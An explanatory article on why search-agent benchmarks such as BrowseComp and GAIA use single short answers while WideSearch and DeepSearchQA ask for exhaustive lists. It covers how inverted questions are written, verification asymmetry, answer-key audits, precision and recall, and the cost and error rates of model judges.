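# Why agent benchmarks favor single short verifiable answers over exhaustive outputs

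## What the two kinds of benchmark ask an agent to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks test search agents, which are language models with access to tools, usually a search engine and a program that opens web pages. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the loop in which a search agent works. The model identifies what information it still lacks, writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough to write its answer. Most benchmarks for these agents consist of questions with one short correct answer. A few require a list or table of everything that meets some condition. The two kinds of task require different work from the agent and very different work from whoever grades it, even though they look similar from the outside.

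### Two example tasks

The first example comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the question. The agent has to name a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, whose backstory involves help from selfless ascetics, who is known for humor, and who had a TV show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man.

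Nothing in that question makes a good search term. Liu and colleagues point out that BrowseComp questions deliberately omit the names, dates and places that a search could start from. So the agent has to guess at candidates, check each one against the clues, and try another route when a candidate fails. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, this can involve tens or even hundreds of websites for a single question. Almost none of that work appears in the output, which is two words long. Once a candidate fits every clue, the agent can stop with fair confidence, because the question has only one answer. The grader only has to check whether the reply names Plastic Man.

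The second example comes from *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 table-filling tasks. The agent must list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 1, 2010 to May 1, 2025. Each concert needs its own row, in chronological order, with the date, the English name of the concert, the country, the city and the venue. The correct table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells, and runs from a Fearless Tour date in Brisbane in February 2010 to an Eras Tour date in Vancouver in December 2024.

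Anyone with a browser could look up any one of those concerts in a minute or so, but finding all of them is difficult. The agent must work out which tours fall inside the window, find the dates of each, and carry several hundred rows into one table without dropping or duplicating any. It must also make a stopping decision, the judgment that it has found everything and can end the search, and it gets much less help with that than it did with Plastic Man. The window runs almost five months past the last show, so the agent must establish that no concert took place in those months. A blank stretch at the end of the table looks the same whether there were no concerts or the agent stopped looking. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe this as telling absence of evidence from evidence of absence.

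Grading also takes more steps. The scoring program that Wong and colleagues built first checks that the reply is a readable table with the right columns, and gives zero if it isn't. It then pairs the agent's rows with the correct ones by date and compares each pair cell by cell. The date, concert name and country must match as text, while a language model checks whether the city and venue names refer to the same places. Missed rows and made-up rows both lower the agent's score.

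*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean counterpart to WideSearch, includes a much smaller task that shows the two things such a table requires. The agent must list every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with each one's parent company, launch year, main hub and current fleet size. It has to name all nine airlines, without leaving out Aero K or inventing a tenth. It also has to look up the fleet sizes, because no page lists them beside the airlines' names. Wong and colleagues call the first part entity set identification and the second attribute filling.

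A task can be exhaustive even if it has only the first part. For example, one question printed by Gupta and colleagues requires only the names of all countries that, according to World Bank data for 2023, have between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years, and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%.

In a single-answer benchmark, each question has one short correct answer, such as a name, a date or a number, as in the Plastic Man question. In an exhaustive-answer benchmark, the agent must return every item that meets a condition, as in the concert list task. The division isn't strict. Gupta and colleagues' DeepSearchQA is known mainly for its lists but also contains single-answer questions. GAIA, an earlier benchmark, is clearly the single-answer kind but accepts a short comma-separated list when a question calls for one.

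### Answer keys and scores

Both kinds of benchmark need an answer key, a set of reference answers that a person or program uses to score the agent's output. There are two common ways to compare an output with the key.

The simpler grading method is exact match, which cleans up the format of both answers and then checks whether the strings or numbers are the same. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) uses exact match or something very close to it. In one question, the agent must report the actual enrollment, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website, of a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018. The correct answer is 90. To make the comparison work, the agent must leave out things like units and thousands separators unless the question calls for them.

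Exact match can fail when a correct answer has several wordings. The usual remedy is a model judge, a language model that checks whether the agent's answer means the same thing as the answer key. For instance, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) follows the official BrowseComp procedure, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels each answer correct or incorrect.

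With single answers, the benchmark's score is then just the share of questions that the agent got right. Lists need something finer, since a list can be partly right, and it can be wrong in two directions. Gupta and colleagues borrow the standard measures from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. Write $S$ for the set of items that the agent returned and $G$ for the set in the answer key. Then

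$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the agent returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the answer key has 10 items and the agent returns 8, of which 6 are correct. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 combines the agent's two kinds of mistake (two wrong items and four missing ones) into a single score of 0.67.

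F1 uses the harmonic mean because an ordinary average can hide very low recall. An agent that returns one of the 10 correct items and stops has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 is 0.18, which is closer to how most people would judge a list missing nine tenths of its items. But F1 alone doesn't show whether an agent missed correct items or included wrong ones. An agent that returns 20 items, including all 10 correct ones, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.67. The agent that returned 8 items has the same F1, though it missed four of the correct ones.

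The strictest measure, strict success, is the share of tasks whose whole output matches the answer key, with nothing missing, wrong or extra. The agent with 6 correct items out of 8 gets no credit for that task, and neither does the one with 20. An agent that gets a single venue wrong among the 2,665 cells of the concert table also fails the task. Gupta and colleagues call a response that passes this test "fully correct". Wong and colleagues call the share of tables that pass it the success rate and treat it as their main measure, though they also compute F1 over rows and over individual cells.

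When a question has one answer, these distinctions mostly disappear. If the agent gives one reply, precision, recall, F1 and strict success are all 1 or all 0. Gupta and colleagues imagine an agent that gives two, replying "Brazil and Italy" when someone asks who won the 1994 World Cup. That reply would have a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, but a single-answer benchmark counts it as a failure. Adding doubtful items to raise the chance of including the correct ones is called hedging. A single-answer benchmark can rule it out with one line in the grading instructions, but an exhaustive-answer benchmark can only penalize wrong items through precision, because the agent is supposed to return many items and a doubtful one may well be correct.

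Coverage means how much of what the agent should have found it did find, and recall measures coverage only when the answer key is complete. In the earlier example, the agent returned 8 items, and two were marked wrong. If those two do meet the condition but the person who wrote the key overlooked them, the true set has 12 items. The agent's real precision is then 1.0, its real recall is 8/12, or 0.67, and its F1 should have been 0.80. The grader still reports an F1 of 0.67, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the score.

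### How the formats arrived

The single-answer format is older than search agents. Jeong traces it back through the question-answering datasets of the late 2010s, such as TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, all of which grade one answer per question. Research on questions with many correct answers scattered across pages existed too, but it was a sideline. The benchmarks that matter most for the comparison came out within a little over two years:

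- **GAIA (November 2023).** Mialon and colleagues wrote 466 questions for general AI assistants, simple in concept for people but tedious to work through, each with one short correct answer.
- **SimpleQA (2024).** Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short factual questions, each with a "single, indisputable answer", to test what models know rather than how well they search.
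- **BrowseComp (April 2025).** OpenAI kept the short answer and made it far harder to find, with what *LakeQA* (2026) calls "needle-in-a-haystack" questions, which people wrote by starting from a known fact.
- **WideSearch (August 2025).** Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, published 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that each require a complete table.
- **DeepSearchQA (January 2026).** Google researchers described 900 questions across 17 fields, many of which require a complete list; Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, had already announced the benchmark the month before.

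Wong and colleagues sort the work of search agents into three types according to what makes it hard. The first is finding a hidden fact, the "I can't find it" problem, where they place GAIA and BrowseComp. The second is writing a research report on a complex topic, the "I can't write it well" problem. The third is collecting facts at scale, which a person could do if the volume weren't overwhelming. For example, a financial analyst might need every company in a sector that meets certain revenue and growth criteria. They rate this third type as straightforward but repetitive, and the least difficult of the three for a human. Report writing can be set aside because grading a report requires judgments of logic, depth and insight that can't be checked against an answer key.

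The names in this area are easy to confuse. Wong and colleagues use "DeepSearch" to mean finding a hidden fact, whereas DeepSearchQA tests whether an agent can produce a complete list.

Other papers make much the same distinction in terms of depth and breadth. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) divides search benchmarks into those that test depth of reasoning, such as GAIA and BrowseComp, and those that test width of information, such as WideSearch. *AgentFugue* (2026) contrasts the two by the work the agent must do. A WideSearch task takes many partly independent searches, and the agent has to keep the results organized and avoid omissions. These terms are useful, but they conflate how hard the information is to find with how much of it the agent must return. A task can require both a long chain of steps and an exhaustive list. In one DeepSearchQA task, the agent starts from an index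 of house prices in 65 British cities and must narrow the list by green space, then by employment, then by clean air zones. Depth alone therefore doesn't force a benchmark to ask for one short answer, and that choice needs a separate explanation.

Exhaustive-answer benchmarks are now used alongside single-answer ones. The agentic search chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 has sections on both BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. But exhaustive-answer benchmarks remain the exception. In June 2026, Jeong wrote that web-agent benchmarks "overwhelmingly measure depth". Gupta and colleagues want this to change, but they call the single-answer format a deliberate and highly effective strategy because it made automated grading cheap and objective. The reasons short answers became the usual format therefore largely concern how much work it takes to write the question,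 grade the reply and be sure of the answer key, compared with doing the same for a list. Single-answer questions don't directly test whether an agent that can track down Plastic Man can also return all 533 concerts and know that it has them all.

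## How questions are written backwards from one known answer

InfoQ describes a BrowseComp question as an "inverted question", because the writer starts with a fact and then builds a question that makes the fact "hard to find but easy to verify". This order is a large part of why single-answer benchmarks take little work to create, since the writer never has to solve the question and has the answer key from the start.

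### From a fact to a finished question

BrowseComp's writers had to start from short answers that nobody could dispute and that would not change over time. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) used the same method to build *BrowseComp-ZH*, a benchmark for the Chinese web. They recruited ten annotators with master's or doctoral degrees, who each picked at least five topics from a list of eleven that included film, medicine and geography. For each topic, the annotators looked for facts that a reliable source could confirm without interpretation, and avoided anything widely known.

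The writer then collects other facts about the answer and turns them into clues. One BrowseComp-ZH question asks for the name of a well-known Chinese TV drama. The clues are that the actress in the second female role entered the entertainment industry in 1993, the female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou in Zhejiang province, and the male lead performed at the televised Spring Festival Gala six years later. The answer is *Love of Parents*. A search for any one of those facts would turn up many people unconnected to the drama.

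Zhou and colleagues typically combined at least two kinds of condition in each question, such as a time and a place. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, requires at least four steps or constraints per question. In some of its questions, all the clues bear directly on the answer, and in others the solver has to find one thing to know what to look for next.

A writer can also make a clue vaguer if it gives too much away. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training and evaluating search agents, formalizes this step as a many-to-one map that replaces a recognizable entity with a broader concept. In the TV drama question, such a map might turn "Huzhou" into "a city in Zhejiang", which is harder to search for because it fits more places.

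BrowseComp's writers then tested each question's difficulty. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI's o1 and an early version of its deep research model all failed the question, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for any of five Google searches. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer. According to *LakeQA*, if a second person found the answer within that time, the writer added criteria to the question.

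For each BrowseComp-ZH question, the annotators tried three keyword combinations on each of three search engines (Baidu, Bing and Google). They also gave the question to GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search switched on, and revised it if both kept finding the answer with little effort. That left 480 questions. The annotators then attempted one another's questions for ten minutes each, using search engines but no language models. They solved 76, which Zhou and colleagues removed, leaving 404.

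If testing shows that a question is too easy, the writer changes the clues but keeps the same answer, then tests the question again. Adding a clue helps mainly by letting the writer remove a more specific clue, or make it vaguer, without making other answers correct. An extra clue doesn't automatically make the question harder, because it also gives the searcher one more thing to look up.

But tests against current models go out of date. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six newer models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without any search tools. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once from memory alone, and the weakest of the six got 20.4%. In response, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact from the previous 90 days. They also raised the thresholds, rejecting a question if its answer appeared in the first three pages of search results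 or if any one of three testers solved it within 30 minutes. Every model scored below 2% on the new questions without tools. The higher thresholds took more of the testers' time, but the answers were still as short and easy to grade as before.

### How the clues narrow the field

An invented example shows how the clues work together. Suppose 20,000 authors published a first novel in English in the 1970s, and the question writer picks an obscure one of these novels, *The Tide Ledger*. The question gives the decade and four clues.

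| Clue | Share of novels that fit | Novels that fit this clue alone | Other novels expected to fit every clue so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author had trained as a doctor | 1 in 100 | 200 | 200 |
| The story takes place mostly on an island | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| The novel later became a radio play | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 1 |
| The publisher closed within two years | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Each clue alone leaves at least 200 novels to search, but someone with a title in mind can check it with about four lookups.

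After three clues, it looks as though the field has narrowed to one novel, and a careless writer might stop there. That would be a mistake. The writer chose the clues to fit *The Tide Ledger*, so it fits with certainty, and the 1 in the table is the number of *other* novels that probably fit too. If there are $N$ other novels and each has a chance $p$ of fitting every clue, the chance that none of them does is

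$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

With three clues, $Np$ is 1 and the answer has a 37% chance of being unique. The fourth clue lowers $Np$ to 0.05 and raises the chance to 95%. To add it, the writer looks up one more fact about a novel they already know.

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and real clues often aren't. If doctors who practised on islands were more likely to write novels set on islands, more rivals would remain than the table shows.

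What the writer is aiming for is simple to state. *Glasseek* requires that the clues in a finished question jointly identify the target, even though some of them are broad. If $E$ is the set of everything that could be an answer and $a$ is the intended one, then

$$\{x \in E : x \text{ fits every clue}\} = \{a\}.$$

Real BrowseComp questions seem to consist largely of clues that are weak on their own. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) rechecked BrowseComp by hand, kept 830 of its questions and paired them with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to split each of these questions into clues and write a vaguer version with only two of the weak ones. The model then looked for a different answer that fit both clues. It found one for at least 699 of the 830 questions, and the original versions of those questions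 had between 2 and 20 additional clues. The figure is rough because the same model wrote and checked the vague versions, and it counted a rival answer as fitting when the documents didn't mention the relevant fact.

### Why checking is so much cheaper than solving

Inverted questions rely on asymmetry of verification, which means that checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. Jason Wei, the first author of the BrowseComp paper, discussed this property in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* in July 2025, with BrowseComp as one of his examples. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Some tasks are close to symmetric, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Other tasks can take longer to check than to do, such as writing an essay that then has to be fact-checked.

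Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared the work of looking for an answer with the work of checking one by counting a search agent's calls to its search tool. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls when looking for an answer and 18.0 when checking one. On BrowseComp-ZH the figures were 48.3 and 9.0. The gap was much smaller on GAIA, whose questions are easier, at 17.4 and 10.6. The BrowseComp ratio of about four to one probably understates the gap between finding a correct answer and checking one, because most of those 75 calls went into wrong answers. GLM-4.5 got only 19% to 27% of the questions right in a single attempt, depending on how long the researchers made it keep searching.

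Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify in a way that is useful for training AI:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are.

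The Plastic Man question meets all of these except continuous reward, since an answer is either right or wrong. Wei doesn't see that as much of an obstacle, because averaging over many questions produces a graded score. He writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the other four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. He doesn't support this with a survey, but it fits the history of question-answering tests fairly well. Exhaustive-answer benchmarks do better on continuous reward, because a list can be 60% complete, but worse on low noise whenever the answer key has gaps.

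The essay also points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the research in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance. With a good set of test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. Preparation helps less with some tasks, such as Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous Dutch players would help, but many replies would still take work to check.

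The grader can use the list to accept a name but not to reject one, because nobody claimed that the list contained every Dutch player. If the reply is an obscure goalkeeper from the 1950s who isn't on the list, the grader can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

An inverted question has one prepared answer, and its writer claims that no other answer is correct. If that claim is true, the grader can reject any other answer without looking anything up, so wrong answers are as easy to grade as right ones. A benchmark that asks for exhaustive answers needs a similar guarantee that nothing correct is missing from a longer list, which is much harder to provide.

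### Checking an item and checking a list

Write the conditions in a question as $P_1, \dots, P_k$. To check one candidate $c$, someone has to establish that

$$P_1(c) \text{ and } P_2(c) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } P_k(c).$$

That takes $k$ lookups, all of them about $c$. To check that a list $L$ is complete, someone has to establish that

$$\text{for every } x \text{ not in } L, \text{ at least one of } P_1(x), \dots, P_k(x) \text{ is false.}$$

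This is a statement about everything that isn't on the list.

The invented question becomes exhaustive if its last two clues are removed and it asks for every first novel published in English in the 1970s that was written by a doctor and set mainly on an island. About eleven novels should qualify, including *The Tide Ledger*. Checking that those eleven belong on the list takes 22 lookups, but checking that the list is complete means ruling out the other 19,989. A novel is ruled out as soon as it fails one condition, so a reliable register of doctors who wrote novels would cut the job to fewer than 200 books. Without one, somebody has to go through the authors looking for doctors, which is the same work as answering the question, so the task moves from the Sudoku end of Wei's range toward the 900-digit sum.

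It is still easy to show that the list is incomplete, because anyone who finds a twelfth novel needs only two lookups to prove that it belongs. There is no equally short way to show that the list is complete, because a search that finds no twelfth novel may have missed one.

In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) took questions from four existing datasets, including BrowseComp-Plus and DeepSearchQA, and checked whether each still had a well-supported answer in a fixed collection of 553 million documents. When a search found no evidence about a possible item, they counted that neither for nor against it. They accepted a set as complete if a document listed all its members or gave their number, or if the question defined a closed domain and they had checked everything in it. Otherwise, they searched for plausible candidates and needed evidence to exclude each one. In the questions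 with sets and totals, about 35% of the reasoning steps they verified served only to rule something out.

This is why making a question harder takes much less work in the single-answer format than in the list format. Suppose the writer of the single-answer question changes "became a radio play" to "was adapted for another medium". More novels now fit, so the writer may need another clue to exclude them, but *The Tide Ledger* is still the answer. If the writer of the list question changes "trained as a doctor" to "worked in health care", they have to find every nurse, dentist and pharmacist who wrote an island novel and add them to the answer key. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had to repeat the full checks of evidence and completeness whenever a revision changed the answer to a set question.

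### Whether the one answer is really the only one

The argument so far has a weak point, because "Only *The Tide Ledger* fits" is also a claim about the other 19,999 novels. A single-answer question is a list question with one entry, and its author can't prove that the list is complete either. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues treat uniqueness and completeness as the same kind of problem, because both depend on excluding plausible alternatives. They note that a guarantee would require checking every document in their collection, which isn't feasible.

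According to *LakeQA*, BrowseComp's writers added qualifiers to each question until the known fact was the only answer. They had to judge when that was true, because they could not check the rest of the web. There is now some evidence on how often such judgments are wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether their questions had only one answer. They gave the 404 questions that had survived the difficulty tests to the best-performing AI systems available, including OpenAI's deep research agent, Perplexity and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whenever a system's answer differed from the key, an annotator checked whether it met all the conditions. This showed that 115 of the questions (28%) had at least two valid answers, although well-qualified people had written them to have one. Zhou and colleagues rejected all 115, leaving the 289 questions in BrowseComp-ZH.

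Even this test finds another valid answer only if one of the systems suggests it. OpenAI's agent, the best system evaluated on the final benchmark, answered only 42.9% of the questions correctly. Systems that missed the intended answer that often presumably missed some valid alternatives too.

Other teams have since used similar procedures. For LiveBrowseComp, several language models propose many candidates, three people check them without knowing one another's identity, and a fourth cross-checks the results. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used one AI agent to search for rival answers and another to check the evidence for and against each, and then one of the researchers reviewed the findings. They excluded a question if they couldn't determine whether a plausible alternative qualified.

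Audits of BrowseComp itself have found fewer problems. Chen and colleagues had 14 university students spend more than 400 hours on the questions, and removed 13, about 1%, because the answer was ambiguous or not unique. They dropped most of the other questions for unrelated reasons, such as missing evidence or pages they couldn't download. One of the 13 asks for the username of the author of a story on an internet forum, but the story credits three usernames. The students' job was to confirm that the evidence supported the given answer. They weren't told to look for other answers, so they would have noticed another valid one mostly by luck.

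Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, did look for others. Their method splits a question into separate conditions and has a model mark each one as supported, contradicted or not found for every candidate answer. They applied it to 200 of the 830 questions that Chen and colleagues had kept, and let it keep checking candidates after one had met every condition. They then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand and confirmed 10 errors, or 5% of the sample. Some were questions with several valid answers. In one, the agent has to name the team that an esports player was previously on. The key listed only Jin Air Green Wings, so an agent that replied "Ever8 Winners" would have been marked wrong, even though the player, Park "Teddy" Jin-seong, had been on that team in 2016. Zhao and colleagues changed the key to accept either team or a third answer.

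It is hard to tell a valid rival answer from a near miss, because wrong answers often fit most of the clues. Zhao and colleagues examined five wrong answers from each of two models and found that 43% of the individual conditions were supported for GPT-5-mini and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. *K-BrowseComp* includes cases where the model "finds a plausible alternative answer" in its classification of agents' failures. Someone has to check every condition to know whether such an answer is really a failure.

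The audits also revealed the opposite fault, where no answer fits all the clues. Chen and colleagues found a question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. Zhao and colleagues found one that treated the author of a 2023 article and a namesake who had won an architecture medal as the same person. This mistake is easy to make when writing backwards, because someone who gathers facts about a name never has to follow the clues forward, as a solver would, and so never notices that they lead to two different people.

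These error rates aren't directly comparable. The 28% comes from draft questions that nobody had yet screened for alternative answers, while the 1% and 5% come from a finished benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues' figure includes faulty clues as well as alternative answers. All of them are probably too low, since each counts only the problems somebody found. An error rate of around 5% is tolerable when agents get half the questions right, but it becomes a problem when the best agents score above 90%, because the remaining differences between them may come mostly from errors in the answer key.

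Writers can deal with doubt about missed answers more easily in a single-answer question than in a list question. A writer who worries about a rival to *The Tide Ledger* can add the fourth clue, which cuts the expected number of rivals from 1 to 0.05, or discard the question and write another. Adding clues to the list question is harder, because a clue that excludes an unknown twelfth novel will probably exclude some of the eleven known ones too. By the time the writer can be confident that the list is complete, it may contain only one novel.

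## How a single short answer is graded, and what that costs

When a question has one settled answer, grading a reply takes one comparison. But graders differ in what they count as a match, so the same reply can pass with one grader and fail with another.

### One reply, three graders

Wei and colleagues illustrate SimpleQA's grading with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", and an agent might reply, "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game".

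A strict exact-match grader would reject this correct reply because of the eight words after the name. GAIA avoids the problem by telling the agent in advance how to format its answer. The agent can write out its thoughts but must finish with a marked final answer in as few words as possible, without articles or abbreviations. The scoring program cleans up that answer according to whether the key contains a number, a string or a list, then compares it with the key. An agent that gives only "Wout Weghorst" as its final answer passes.

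The same program can grade a short comma-separated list by applying the number or string rules to each item. It still treats the list as one answer, so it marks a list with a missing item wrong. The program also needs to clean up formatting before it compares answers. One GAIA question asks for an astronaut's last name and a number of minutes, with a comma as the thousands separator, but the key reads "White; 5876". A literal comparison would fail an agent that wrote "5,876" as instructed.

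SimpleQA uses a language model as its grader. The model receives the question, the key and the reply, and returns one letter meaning correct, incorrect or not attempted. The Weghorst reply is correct because it contains the answer in the key and doesn't contradict it. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The grader's instructions also allow misspelled names and replies that leave out information obvious from the question.

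The third grade helps show whether a model has fewer correct answers because it lacks knowledge or because it guesses less often. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%, but 44.5% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two.

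BrowseComp's model judge, GPT-4o, compares a browsing agent's final answer with the key in much the same way. It should accept the full Weghorst sentence without any special formatting. But it has only two labels, correct and incorrect, so an agent that says it doesn't know gets the same score as one that names the wrong player.

### The price of a grading call

SimpleQA's original grading prompt is 963 words long. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected version of the benchmark, lengthened the prompt to 1,124 words. With the question and the reply, the longer prompt comes to roughly 2,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies count when they charge for text. A few sentences from the judge explaining its grade would add about 100 tokens.

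OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current flagship model, and 20 times as much for GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic has the same two prices for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. At list prices, grading therefore costs about this much:

| Judge | One answer | 1,266 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.00025 | $0.32 |
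| GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.005 | $6.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.01 | $12.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.025 | $31.65 |

A judge that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before grading would cost nearly three times as much, but still far less than running the agent usually costs.

People can also grade cheaply when they have an answer key. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates compared models' answers with reference answers. Each worked for about six hours and received a $75 gift card, and together they made 10,800 judgments. Each judgment therefore took about six seconds and cost about two cents, slightly less than a call to GPT-6 Astra. Their majority verdicts agreed strongly with a model judge's.

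At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, an expert who needs ten minutes to assess a reply costs $16.67 per reply, or about $21,100 for 1,266 replies. GPT-6 Sol can grade the same number of short answers for $6.33. Ten minutes is reasonable for an expert who has no answer key and must work out the answer. Mialon and colleagues report that people took between 6 and 17 minutes to answer GAIA questions, depending on difficulty.

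### How judge errors change the score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Let $p$ be the agent's true accuracy, $r$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and $a$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a.$$

If $p$ is 0.50, $r$ is 0.02 and $a$ is 0.01, the observed accuracy is $0.490 + 0.005$, or 0.495. The judge misgrades 1.5% of the answers but moves the score by only half a percentage point, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

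*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. The observed score is too high when the true accuracy $p$ is below $a/(a+r)$, because the judge sees many wrong answers that it can accept by mistake, and too low when $p$ is above it, because the judge sees many correct answers that it can reject by mistake. Here the crossover is at one third, and an agent with a true accuracy of 90% scores 88.3%.

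The measured difference between two agents' accuracies is the true difference multiplied by $1-r-a$. Agents with true accuracies of 50% and 60% would score 49.5% and 59.2%, so their ranking stays the same if the judge has the same error rates for both. Those rates may differ because model judges sometimes favor their own writing, although a two-word answer has very little style to favor.

A short answer limits both error rates because the judge makes only one comparison and has little text to interpret. The judge can still make mistakes, but it doesn't have to decide whether a paragraph is thorough enough or whether one bad sentence outweighs four good ones. Grading a long list can require hundreds of comparisons, each with a chance of error.

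The measured error rates for short answers are mostly low. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the SimpleQA grader on two. They also had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The grader marked 56 of that person's answers wrong, 15 of them by mistake. If all the answers it accepted were right, it rejected 15 of 959 correct answers, which makes $r$ about 1.6%. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human labeled 50 replies per model for each type of question and agreed with the model judge on 98.0% of the replies to single-answer questions.

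Agreement is often lower when the judge has more to interpret:

- **Legal answers.** In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It rejected about 15% of the answers that people considered correct, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. People put the model's accuracy at 72.0%, while the judge put it at 62.1%.
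- **Exam answers.** For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a judge applied a marking scheme to open-ended answers from Brazilian university entrance exams. It agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of the criteria, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Most of its mistakes were too lenient.
- **Scientific reviews.** In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. It missed about 13% of the similar pairs.

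These studies used different judges and different material, so they don't isolate the effect of length. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) even found that its judge was slightly more accurate on long answers (94%) than on short ones (92%). But that judge assessed individual facts within the long answers, so it was making one small comparison at a time. This suggests that the number and clarity of the comparisons matter more than the length of the text.

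To find the short answers that are hardest to grade consistently, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times with its randomness turned up, then read the replies whose marks varied most. Some were correct but added information. Others gave approximate numbers or claimed that the requested fact didn't exist. They therefore revised the prompt so that the grader considers only the part of a reply that answers the question. If a reply lists several candidates, the grader should mark the one given as the final answer, and count the question as not attempted if there isn't one.

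Researchers can also correct a score for the judge's mistakes. People grade a sample of the replies, which gives estimates of $r$ and $a$, and then solving the equation above for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - a}{1-r-a}.$$

In the example, this is $(0.495-0.01)/0.97$, or 0.50. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. Reusing one sample's error rates for other models also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. With a good judge and short answers, the correction is usually too small to be worth much effort. But in Lee and colleagues' example, a poor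 judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so a true accuracy of 50% would appear as 60%.

### Why the number of questions matters

Even a perfect judge can't remove sampling error. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked, and an agent might have done better or worse on a different set. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one set to another. For $n$ independent questions it is

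$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

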